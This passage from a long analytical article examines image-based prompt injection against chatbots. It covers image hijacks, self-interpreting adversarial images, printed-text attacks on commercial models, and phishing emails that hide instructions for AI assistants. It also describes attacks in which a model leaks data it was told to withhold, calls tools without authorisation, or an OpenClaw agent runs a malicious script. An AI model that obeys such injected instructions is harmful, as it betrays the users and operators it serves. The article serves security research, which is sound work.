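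The counterargument is that a jailbreaker has chosen to see dangerous material and is usually prepared for it, while someone who asks about a picture hasn't chosen this and may be a child or a person in crisis. If the picture circulates widely, a few of the people who ask about it will be vulnerable, even if nearly everyone else ignores the reply. An attacker could also choose the recipient, as a bully might by sending the picture to a classmate. Someone with a grudge against the chatbot's operator might only want a screenshot of the reply.

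Arson is also a rather poor choice for an attacker who wants to hurt people, because it is so conspicuous. Bad medical advice would be harder to recognise, and the attacker would search for the pixels in the same way. In the laptop experiment, people mainly resisted bad advice that contradicted something they already knew, and many people know even less about drug interactions than about passwords.

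Some evidence suggests that dangerous replies hurt people. A document published by the Iowa Attorney General lists poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis among the incidents connected with generative AI. It attributes harm to flattering and delusional output, and its victims include children, the elderly, people with mental illness and people with no earlier vulnerability. None of these incidents involved an attacker's image, and encouraging a delusion over many conversations is very different from giving an odd reply about a painting. Dialog poisoning is closer to these cases than a single phishing message is, because it can affect everything the chatbot writes for the rest of the conversation.

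The attack is worth taking seriously mainly because it suggests that a stranger can decide what a chatbot talks about with someone else, at least on a small open model from 2023. Some of the subjects a stranger could choose are more dangerous than arson, and the example is only weak evidence that somebody will burn down a house.

### Lawsuits over dangerous replies

The company that runs the chatbot also faces legal risk. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts over the safety of ChatGPT. These lawsuits do not concern injected images, but they show that harmful output to users can already lead to legal action.

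According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states accuse ChatGPT of promoting violence and suicide, assisting with them or failing to discourage them. They also object to dangerous medical advice and to replies that encouraged delusions. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition cites earlier lawsuits by bereaved parents. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. In another, parents say it told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and he died.

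The states are suing under consumer protection laws. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders forcing OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had brought a similar case in June. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while falsely assuring users that it was safe.

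These are allegations, and OpenAI points to the protections it has built for children. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) also quotes its spokesperson calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

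The states' main charge is about what OpenAI told its customers. A company that had advertised its chatbot as safe for children could face the same charge if a picture made the chatbot give a child arson instructions, whoever had made the picture. Bernard and Hendrix mention that the states criticise some of ChatGPT's safeguards as easy to get around, which is probably as close as the suits come to discussing deliberate attacks. Fortune reports that the states also argue the harms were foreseeable. An operator would struggle to call image injection unforeseeable, because researchers have been publishing demonstrations of it since 2023.

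The operator could argue that an outsider deliberately caused the reply, a defence that doesn't fit the present cases. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this, since the operator might still have been able to prevent the attack. The defence would also be hard to prove. The child's parents would have a chat log in which someone asks about a painting and the chatbot explains how to burn down a house. To blame the picture, the operator would need the original file and would have to show that its pixels, rather than the model's own failings, caused the reply.

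## Images that draw a normal answer with a malicious link added

The Cornell Tech examples showed that an image can control a chatbot's reply, but not how reliably it does so across different prompts. Bailey, Ong and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in *Image Hijacks* (2024), which originally appeared in 2023, at about the same time as the Cornell Tech paper. They define an image hijack as a picture with computed pixel changes that controls how a vision-language model behaves, whatever the user types.

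### One image, a thousand questions

To find such a picture, Bailey and colleagues decided which reply the attacker would want to each of many questions. They then searched for pixel changes that made all those replies likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{q \in C} L\big(\theta(q,\; x^I+\delta),\; B(q)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of questions, $q$ is one of them, and $B(q)$ is the reply the attacker wants to $q$. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the phishing image. If $B(q)$ is the same sentence for every question, the result is a fixed message. But $B(q)$ can also vary with the question, so an attacker can aim for replies that fit what the user asked.

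The questions came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for language models. Bailey and colleagues tested the finished images on 1,000 instructions that they had not used in the search. They targeted a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters. One attack aimed to make the model always reply with an invitation to download a guide from a malicious website. The researchers counted only exact matches as successes, because a garbled web address is useless to an attacker.

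The colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255. When an attacker could change each value by up to 8, LLaVA gave exactly the attacker's sentence in 99% of cases. The rate was 94% with changes of up to 4 and zero with changes of up to 2. An attacker might control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement on a page that an assistant reads as a screenshot. A patch in a fixed position worked 95% of the time when it covered 7% of the pixels, but a patch whose position varied had to fill about half the picture. The best text-search method of the time, which added 32 tokens to the user's message, produced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time. It usually failed because LLaVA wrote the sentence and then kept going.

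Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Like the Cornell Tech group, they couldn't give a picture the same vectors as a written prompt, so they compared outputs instead. They recorded the probabilities LLaVA assigned to each next token when its prompt included the false statement, then looked for a picture that produced the same probabilities without the statement. With the best image, which had no limit on pixel changes, LLaVA's answers to 17 of 20 test questions were consistent with the false location. LLaVA named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

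This took much larger changes to the picture than the fixed sentence did. The false location worked for 5% of the questions with a limit of 8 steps and for 40% with a limit of 32. The test used only twenty questions, but the difference from 99% is large enough to suggest that an attacker who wants flexible answers has to damage the picture more.

An image computed on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model. A single image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% of the time on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

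### Why a fixed message looks out of place

A 99% success rate for a fixed sentence means that LLaVA did not answer the user's request 99% of the time. The "very rare bird" lure in the Cornell Tech sound clip suited a request to describe the sound, but it would have made little sense as a reply to someone who asked how long the recording was, and even less sense if repeated.

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with fixed-message images, using a picture of a diagram from the paper itself. A user asks LLaVA whether the paper is good, and the image makes it reply that the paper is excellent. When the user then asks what a technical term in the paper means, LLaVA repeats the praise. Two of the group, Eugene Bagdasaryan (now Bagdasarian) and Vitaly Shmatikov, had worked on the 2023 paper. The group wanted an image that would let the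 chatbot answer questions but steer every answer towards the attacker's purpose.

They call that purpose a meta-objective. It can be any property of a text, such as a cheerful tone, a political slant or the presence of a certain link. A successful reply has to meet two conditions. In the notation used so far, with $y$ for the reply to question $x^T$ about the altered picture and $z$ for the meta-objective, these are

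$$\alpha(y, z) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(x^T, x^I, y) = 1$$

The function $\alpha$ equals 1 if the reply has the property the attacker wants, and $\beta$ equals 1 if the reply is an appropriate answer to the user's question about the original picture. The fixed phishing message meets the first condition but usually not the second, while an ordinary answer meets only the second. Zhang and colleagues also require the altered picture to look much like the original.

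One example is a chart of a falling share price. The user asks LLaVA how the drop might affect investor confidence. With the unaltered chart, LLaVA replies that confidence could suffer. With the chart altered to make it add a link, LLaVA gives much the same answer, adds some advice about diversifying, and ends by recommending the attacker's site to anyone who wants to learn more about share prices. Another version of the chart leads LLaVA to call the drop an opportunity to buy.

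### Training on varied questions and answers

Their method is based on prompt tuning, which Qi and colleagues had used to explain their jailbreak images. Prompt tuning produces a soft prompt, a set of vectors that need not correspond to any words. An outside attacker can't type vectors into another user's chat, but the image encoder turns every picture into vectors, so a suitable picture can serve as a soft prompt.

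To get example answers that met both conditions, Zhang and colleagues first gave ChatGPT an image with a label for its main subject and asked for questions that people might ask about the image. ChatGPT then answered those questions while following the meta-objective. For the link, it answered normally and added a closing sentence that sent the reader to the attacker's address for more information. If fewer than 80% of the answers served the meta-objective, the researchers generated a new set.

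They then looked for pixel changes that made the target model likely to give those answers to those questions. Bailey and colleagues describe the same kind of search, here with a different $B(q)$ for each question. No single answer could fit all the examples, because only the added sentence stayed the same across questions. The search therefore favoured pixels that left the model able to answer the question but changed how its answer ended. The search took 1 to 3.5 hours per image on one or two graphics processors.

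### How often the link appeared

The experiment used 15 images, 10 from the photograph collection MS COCO and 5 from ImageNet, with 100 questions for each. Zhang and colleagues used 40 of the questions to compute an image and kept the other 60 for testing. They attacked three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all built on language models with 13 billion parameters. The twelve meta-objectives were three kinds of sentiment, formal and informal style, three languages, two political slants, spam and the malicious link. The spam recommended the cryptocurrency Bitconnect as an investment.

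For comparison, the researchers also showed each model the unaltered picture and added the attacker's instruction to the user's message as ordinary text. A real attacker couldn't do this, but it shows how well the model can follow the instruction at all. Without any attack or instruction, the link and the spam never appeared.

| Model | Link, written instruction | Link, altered image | Spam, written instruction | Spam, altered image |
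|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11% | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| LLaVA | 9% | 25% | 9% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | 1% | 31% | 1% | 49% |

These figures must be shares of outputs that satisfy the meta-objective, which is how Zhang and colleagues define the rate in one place. Elsewhere they describe the figures as shares of the images, but 22% of 15 images isn't a whole number. The figures don't show whether every image worked about a quarter of the time or a few worked nearly always and the rest hardly ever. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because one good image would be enough.

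The gap between the link and spam results may come partly from how they were scored. A program searched the answers for an exact copy of the address, so a misspelt address counted as a failure. ChatGPT judged whether an answer promoted Bitconnect, and could accept a loosely worded recommendation.

### Why written instructions did worse

Oddly, the altered images convey an instruction better than the written instruction does. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this results from how developers build these chatbots. Developers start with a language model that can follow many kinds of instruction, then train it further on requests to describe and discuss pictures. This training may have suppressed some of the original model's abilities without removing them. The altered image, acting as a soft prompt, would then activate abilities that written instructions no longer can.

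In some of the other results, an altered image also worked better than a written instruction. LLaVA answered in French 8% of the time when the user's message told it to and 31% of the time with the altered image. MiniGPT-4 declined a written request to talk like Harry Potter but did so when given an image altered to produce that style.

In other tests, written instructions worked better than images. InstructBLIP wrote informally 99% of the time when told to in words, against 21% with the image. LLaVA took a positive tone 68% of the time with written instructions, against 41% with the image. The images' advantage in the link and spam tests may also be due to tuning. The search tuned each image on dozens of examples of the wanted answer, whereas the written instruction was a single, untuned wording. A few worked examples in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

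Computed pixels may also work better than printed words only on small, old models. The three chatbots couldn't read even black letters on a white background, so instructions printed in the picture failed completely. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were generally better at following instructions printed in an image. Of the open models in that test, a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA did best. An attacker may have less reason to use computed pixels on a model that reads and follows instructions well.

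### Whether the answers stayed relevant

To check the second condition, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each answer was relevant to the picture's subject and answered the question. For the spam and link images together, 96% of MiniGPT-4's answers passed, as did 95% of LLaVA's and 97% of InstructBLIP's. For unaltered pictures, 98% to 100% passed. The figure was 0% for answers produced with a jailbreak image made by Qi and colleagues' method under the same limit on pixel changes.

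These percentages cover all the answers, including the majority that contained no link and were therefore easy to keep relevant. The paper doesn't give the share of answers that both contained the link and were relevant. But so few answers were irrelevant that most of those with the link must have been relevant, even if every irrelevant answer contained it. A more serious weakness is that ChatGPT had also written the model answers, so it may have favored replies in the same style.

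Two other checks gave weaker support. Zhang and colleagues asked the attacked models whether the correct label described the picture. MiniGPT-4 agreed for 69% of the unaltered images and 57% of the spam and link images, while InstructBLIP fell from 93% to 73%. They also compared the vectors that the image encoders produced. For MiniGPT-4, the vectors of the altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.58 to those of the originals, compared with 0.69 for pictures that had been blurred, flipped or compressed and 0.54 for unrelated pictures. So the encoder's output had changed a good deal, even though the answers still made sense.

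### Visibility and effect

In the main experiment, each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255. People can see changes that large in many pictures, especially on smooth areas such as sky. Bailey and colleagues still got their fixed sentence 94% of the time with changes of up to 4 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller image changes only on MiniGPT-4 and only for sentiment. Halving the limit to 16 steps reduced the share of positive answers from 44% to 26%. The share for unaltered pictures was 18% in their main results but 8% in the table for this test. With either figure, the attack lost at least half its effect, and MiniGPT-4 would have given between about 31% and 69% of the remaining positive answers without any attack.

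Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change across the picture, which allows larger changes in a few places if the rest stays nearly untouched. The loosest of three such limits produced positive answers 83% of the time, the middle one 40% and the strictest 25%. They regard the strictest as a good balance between stealth and effect, and cite earlier research in which people noticed such changes less. But 25% is not far above 18%, so the least noticeable pictures may have almost no effect. Nobody ran this comparison for link insertion. If its success rate fell in the same way, the rates of 22% to 31% would apply only to pictures with visible damage.

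A later experiment with less visible changes had far less success, though it used a different method. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, computed an image that pushed several small open models towards a chosen phrase, then used a ready-made network to convert it into faint noise that they could add to any photograph. The noise changed colour values by at most 16 steps. Over 6,615 comparisons, it altered the wording of 66.4% of the replies, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's phrase. When the phrase included a web address, the address appeared word for word in 2 of 945 replies. Liu and Lao think the conversion step loses the exact words. That step saves the attacker from computing each photograph separately, but it seems to remove nearly all of the effect. They also warn that some studies count any changed reply as a success, which makes such attacks look much more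 dangerous than they are.

### Waiting for the right question

An attacker can also keep a message from looking out of place by holding it back until the user raises a suitable subject. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) did this with three newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They computed images that made the model answer the first question normally but recommend a particular share, car, phone or political party when the user later asked for such advice. An uploaded image can still affect answers many messages later because the software keeps it in the conversation, so its vectors remain part of the input.

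The search for these images rewarded both a normal answer about the picture and the attacker's answer to a later question, and it varied the length of the conversation between the two. Some images still worked after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, with colour values changed by no more than 8 steps. An image trained only on the attacker's answer almost always failed after the first exchange. Qwen3-VL generally resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

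This makes the attack harder to notice than dialog poisoning, in which the first reply contains the instruction. It also suits recommendations better than links, because the attacker has to guess what the user will eventually ask, and a user who doesn't ask about shares won't see the advice.

### No test with users

Zhang and colleagues measured what the models wrote and left it to future research whether users would find the answers plausible and persuasive, and whether some kinds of slant are more convincing than others. Schlarmann and Hein recruited four people, but only to confirm that their automatic scoring recognised successful attacks.

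The missing evidence matters more here than it did for the fixed phishing message, because the main claim for self-interpreting images is that users won't notice anything wrong. A relevance score from ChatGPT can't establish that. The experiment on chatbot advertising gives the claim some support, since many people overlooked product recommendations inside useful answers, but a web address at the end of an answer is easier to see than a favourable mention of a product.

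### If a thousand people ask

Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question about such an image, all using the model the attacker computed it for. At the measured rates, about 220 would see the link with MiniGPT-4, 250 with LLaVA and 310 with InstructBLIP.

The assumption about the model favors the attack, because hardly anyone uses these three chatbots today and the images transferred least well to GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study. The file also has to reach the model intact, since ordinary JPEG compression removed most of the effect in a test on sentiment.

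The user then has to click the link. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. At that rate, two or three of the thousand would open the attacker's site. At the 12% click rate of the control group in the email experiment by Heiding and colleagues, between 26 and 37 would.

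People report more clicking than this in surveys. In a British survey by Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers 27 markets and reports that about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Nearly half of those users, or 4% of all respondents, said they always or often click through to the source. These answers describe a habit rather than the chance that someone opens a given link, and people may overstate how often they check sources.

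The reasons they gave for clicking are more useful to an attacker than the totals. Among those who click through from chatbots, 51% said they wanted more detail, which is what the added sentence offers. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source. A careful person might therefore open the malicious page while trying to check the answer.

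A visitor who opens the page is defrauded only if the browser doesn't block the site and the visitor enters a password, makes a payment or installs something. No study of image injection has measured how often this happens. If one visitor in ten were defrauded, which is purely an assumption, the thousand questions would produce between zero and four victims.

People often ask more than one question about a picture, which could raise their chance of seeing the link. If each answer had an independent 25% chance of containing it, someone who asked three questions would see it at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.75^3$, or about 58%. The chances are probably not independent, though, since the same image is likely to keep working or keep failing. Schlarmann and Hein point out that an attacker can also test many images and release only the best, so an average over 15 images may understate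 what an attacker could achieve.

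## Tests on commercial chatbots

The images described so far controlled small open-weight models, but most people who ask a chatbot about a picture use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a similar product that runs on a closed model. An attacker without the weights has to either compute the pixel changes on an open model and hope that they also work on the closed one, or print the instructions in the picture as words. Computed pixel changes have mostly failed on closed models. Printed instructions have worked much better on them than on the open chatbots of 2023.

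### Pixel changes computed on open models

Zhang and colleagues also tested their self-interpreting images on models other than the one used to create them. They created the images on MiniGPT-4, searching for pixels that would give its answers a positive, negative or neutral tone. They kept ten versions of the image from each search and counted only the most successful one, which makes the attack look more effective.

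The images transferred reasonably well to other open models. The share of positive answers rose from 13% with unaltered pictures to 47% on LLaVA, and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. On GPT-4o it fell from 28% to 23%, and the share of negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%, so the images were no better than ordinary pictures at making GPT-4o sound positive or negative. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but this may simply be because noisy pictures get flatter descriptions. The comparison included no pictures with random noise to check this.

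Zhang and colleagues call their transfer results robust and give average success rates of 39%, 33% and 80% for the three tones, but those averages leave out GPT-4o. They suggest that OpenAI may process uploaded images in an unknown way, or that GPT-4o's image encoder differs too much from those of the open models. They tested transfer only for tone, but the images that added a malicious link would probably have done no better on GPT-4o, since an exact web address is harder to produce than a particular tone.

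### Conflicting results in 2026

In March 2026, Ding, Xia and colleagues reported much more success in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their search uses several open image encoders instead of a complete chatbot. It changes a photograph until the encoders give it vectors similar to those of a picture of the attacker's sentence. If the closed model's encoder represents pictures similarly, the model should react as though the sentence were there. The method also writes the sentence very faintly across the photograph. Each colour value changes by at most 16 steps out of 255.

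When the researchers asked for a description of the altered photograph, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5.

Six months later, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on newer models with two more demanding goals, making the model reveal private data and making it call a tool, which means triggering an action in connected software, such as a payment. The method got models to reveal private data at most 1% of the time. Its highest success rate with tool calls was 10%, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it never triggered one on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

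Two other methods that rely on computed pixels scored 0% on every model for both goals. One came from earlier research on web agents. Chen and colleagues built the other to see whether a stronger version would succeed. They computed the pixels on three small open chatbots at once, let the pixels change without limit, and aimed directly at the exact text they wanted. This version failed even on a larger model from the same family as one of the three.

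Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as success. Ding and colleagues describe their stricter criterion as a test of whether the model gives the exact sentence, but they had a language model rate how close the reply came in meaning. They counted any rating above 0.3 as a success, where 1 is a perfect match. On GPT-4o the average rating was 0.339. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones would have averaged only about 0.46. A reply could easily score above 0.3 while leaving out the web address that a phishing message depends on.

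Ding and colleagues also tried to make the models answer science questions with a stock phrase saying that none of the options was right. This worked 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini 2.5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. The average ratings almost equal the success rates, so the successful replies must have matched the phrase nearly perfectly. But the phrase is only a few words long and is a normal answer to a multiple-choice question.

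The two groups got nearly the same results when they tested the same thing. Ding and colleagues also tried the older method for web agents, which succeeded between 0% and 7% of the time when they asked for descriptions.

The groups also tested different generations of models. Neither tried the short phrases on GPT-5.5 or the tool calls on GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from harder goals and how much from better models. I think the results are compatible. They suggest that a barely visible change can sometimes push a closed model towards a short phrase, but there's no good evidence that it can produce a complete phishing message. A short false answer can still do harm, for instance when someone asks whether a mushroom is edible.

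### Why an exact text is harder than a label

Altered pictures that fool image classifiers often also fool models the attacker can't inspect. A classifier that sorts images into $K$ categories has only $K$ possible outputs, and the attacker succeeds as soon as the wrong label scores slightly higher than the others. A chatbot with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has $N^L$ possible replies of length $L$, or $10^{100}$ for a 20-token reply and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

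Most of those replies are gibberish that no model would produce, so the number alone exaggerates the difficulty. A bigger obstacle is that, as with the phishing image, the picture has to make the model produce the right token every time. If it transfers so well that each token of the attacker's text has a probability of 80% on the new model, a one-token answer appears 80% of the time, a text of 20 tokens about 1% of the time, and a text of 50 tokens about once in 70,000 attempts. Real sentences are somewhat easier because the earlier words make the later ones more predictable, but this doesn't help with an invented web address or account number.

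Meanwhile, the user's question makes a completely different reply likely. Chen and colleagues add that models differ in how they split text into tokens, how they format conversations and how well they follow instructions, and that any of these differences could stop a picture computed on one model from working on another. They offer this as a possible explanation and didn't test the factors separately.

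A tool call leaves the least room for error. The model has to write it in a special format, with the right name and details, and a single spelling mistake can make it fail.

### Words printed in the picture

Instructions printed in an image avoid the problem of transfer between models because every good commercial model can read. In October 2023, soon after ChatGPT began to accept images, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted a picture that looked like a blank white square but contained writing in a slightly different shade of white. When asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know what the picture was and mentioned a discount at the cosmetics chain Sephora.

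This was a single example, so it gives no success rate. But it came closer to a practical phishing attack than the Cornell Tech image had, because it worked on a very widely used product and required neither the model's weights nor any computation. An attacker could easily have replaced the discount with a malicious link.

Printed words had failed on the open chatbots of that year because those models read poorly. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, however, Ruizhe Zhu found that a range of models could all read text embedded in a photograph, including one with only 3 billion parameters, but only the largest obeyed it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o even obeyed an instruction to describe a different animal from the one in the photograph, but the best open model did not.

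Zhu then compared printed words with transferred pixel changes on the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The model had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and Zhu tried to make it choose a particular wrong one. Zhu computed the pixel changes on a smaller LLaVA with the same image encoder, which should have made transfer easy. The table shows how often the model chose the intended wrong breed.

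| Largest change to a colour value | Printed words | Best transferred pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 steps | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 steps | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Without an attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have chosen any particular wrong breed about 3% of the time. The transferred pixels therefore had only a small effect, even though the attacker only wanted a different label, so the length of the text can't be the whole reason transfer fails. Zhu points out that most of the successful transfer attacks used small pictures, whereas these were much larger.

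Nagaraja and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4-turbo succeeded less often when the words were hidden. Their twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time in bright purple lettering. The highest success rate fell to the 64% mentioned earlier when they matched the lettering to the background colour, and to 10% when they blended each letter into the picture pixel by pixel. None of these tests included a user question that competed with the printed words.

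*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) describes several hundred attacks on four commercial models, some with instructions hidden in medical images. All four models were vulnerable, and the instructions could make them fail to report a tumour. Unlike a phishing link, which has to be clicked, the false answer can cause harm simply by being believed, because a doctor who thinks a scan is clear may leave the tumour untreated. However, the attacker has to get an altered scan into a patient's records, which is much harder than putting a picture on a website.

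### The September 2026 results

In each of 100 tests, Chen and colleagues gave the models a competing task, an ordinary question about a document image. The attacker could add only a line of printed text to the image.

For the private-data goal, the researchers gave the model an invented person's profile, which included facts about health and money, and told it not to reveal this information. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the particular fact the attacker wanted. For the other goal, they told the model to use a tool only if the user's request required it, and counted an attack as successful only if the model called exactly the right tool with exactly the right details.

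| Model | Private data | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |

Chen and colleagues also re-tested an earlier method that prints instructions in images. On these three models, it never extracted private data and triggered tool calls 0% to 18% of the time. Current models often treat words in a picture as part of the document rather than as a command, so attackers can no longer rely on a simple printed instruction.

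The success rates in the table are high because the attacker could query the model up to 1,600 times for each goal and needed only one success. Half of the successful tool-call attacks needed no more than about 32 queries on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 380 on GPT-5.5 and 540 on Opus 4.7. With a single attempt, the success rates were 32%, 6% and 4%, respectively. The 47% is therefore the share of goals the attacker eventually reached, not the chance that an average malicious picture works.

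Luck can't explain most of the results, although a search that stops at the first success can stop at a lucky one, because chatbots answer partly at random. When Chen and colleagues put the texts on different pictures with different questions, the rate for tool calls fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about two thirds of the original success remained. With texts prepared on Opus 4.7, the rates were 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Printed words thus transferred between competing companies' closed models better than computed pixels transferred from open models to closed ones.

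In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to chat platforms such as Discord. The attacker, a stranger in the chat, tried to get the agent to overwrite one of the files that hold its standing instructions. OpenClaw warns its model not to trust such messages. Text alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture raised the rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then sent one of the pictures, together with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

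### Whether a person would see the words

The lettering in the main experiment was easy to read. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the words were barely visible, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to zero on both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the smallest lettering, the rate was 5% on GPT-5.5, 7% on Opus 4.7 and 76% on Gemini. These tests don't show whether GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 couldn't read the faint words or read them and ignored them.

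An attacker who targets GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 therefore has to leave the words where the user can see them. That is a real disadvantage on a holiday photograph, but much less of one on a scanned form or a crowded web page, which people may upload because they don't want to read it. Chen and colleagues tested only models and did not measure how many people would notice the words.

### From tool calls to a phishing message

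Neither goal was to produce a phishing message for a user. Such a message should in some respects be easier to produce than a tool call, because only the address has to be exact and the model doesn't have to take an action its instructions forbid. The private-data results also show that printed words could make these models write things they had been told to withhold.

Leaked information, such as personal data that a user types into the chat, helps the attacker only if it leaves the conversation. This can happen, for instance, when the chatbot replies in a public channel or can send messages.

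A phishing attacker could test pictures on the same commercial model through an ordinary account, without knowing its weights. The attacker wouldn't know the victim's question, so the rates of 30% and 56% are a better guide than 47% and 85%. They may be a little low, because Chen and colleagues changed the picture as well as the question, whereas a real attacker would send the picture that had worked in testing. The experiment placed the picture in the user's message, as happens when someone uploads a file. Chen and colleagues expect less success when a picture reaches the model through a tool.

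Rates could also be lower in practice, because the researchers queried the models directly and a finished product may have additional filters. Companies may also have trained their models to be wary of unfamiliar links, which these tests didn't measure. It still seems likely that a persistent attacker could have got a phishing link into some replies from all three models, though probably not with invisible lettering on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. The results are much weaker evidence about arson instructions, which a model might still refuse to give.

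### Newer models

The tests above all used models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. A system card is a company's report on its safety tests of a new model. The results below cover prompt injection in general and don't separate images from text, so they are only indirect evidence about malicious images.

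Tests on Claude models suggest progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, but only with a setting called Auto Mode turned on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, reports further improvement against indirect injection.

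However, 15 attempts are very few compared with 1,600, and a test that stopped there would have missed most of the tool-call attacks that eventually worked on Opus 4.7. Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real attacks, finding no successes among them is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

The system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows that repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much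 harder to attack than others. This is the closest of these results to a test with images, because agents usually read a graphical interface from screenshots.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed the injection into the chat and higher rates when it came through tools or external content. An uploaded picture resembles both routes, because it arrives in the user's message but a stranger may have made it.

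Anthropic lists vision among Fable 5.2's improvements. Better vision could help an attacker, because a model that reads small or faint text more reliably can also follow instructions written in it, unless training has taught the model to treat that text as part of the picture rather than as commands.

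## Hidden instructions found in real emails, websites and image files

Criminals already hide instructions for AI systems in emails and web pages. In the cases that security companies described in most detail in 2026, the attackers used text or code and no images. The known attacks through image files came from security companies and university researchers, who made them to show that the weakness exists. One example is the picture that Chen and colleagues sent to a real OpenClaw agent.

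### Phishing emails aimed at AI assistants

On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that also contained instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), Barracuda analysed one campaign and didn't say how widespread it was. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It had a password-protected attachment, which security scanners have trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware.

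The hidden text gave the attacker a second chance if the recipient ignored the email. An assistant that followed it would describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, and the recipient might then open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a made-up priority task to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might send money to the attacker. In both cases the lure would appear as the assistant's own advice, as it did with the Cornell Tech phishing image.

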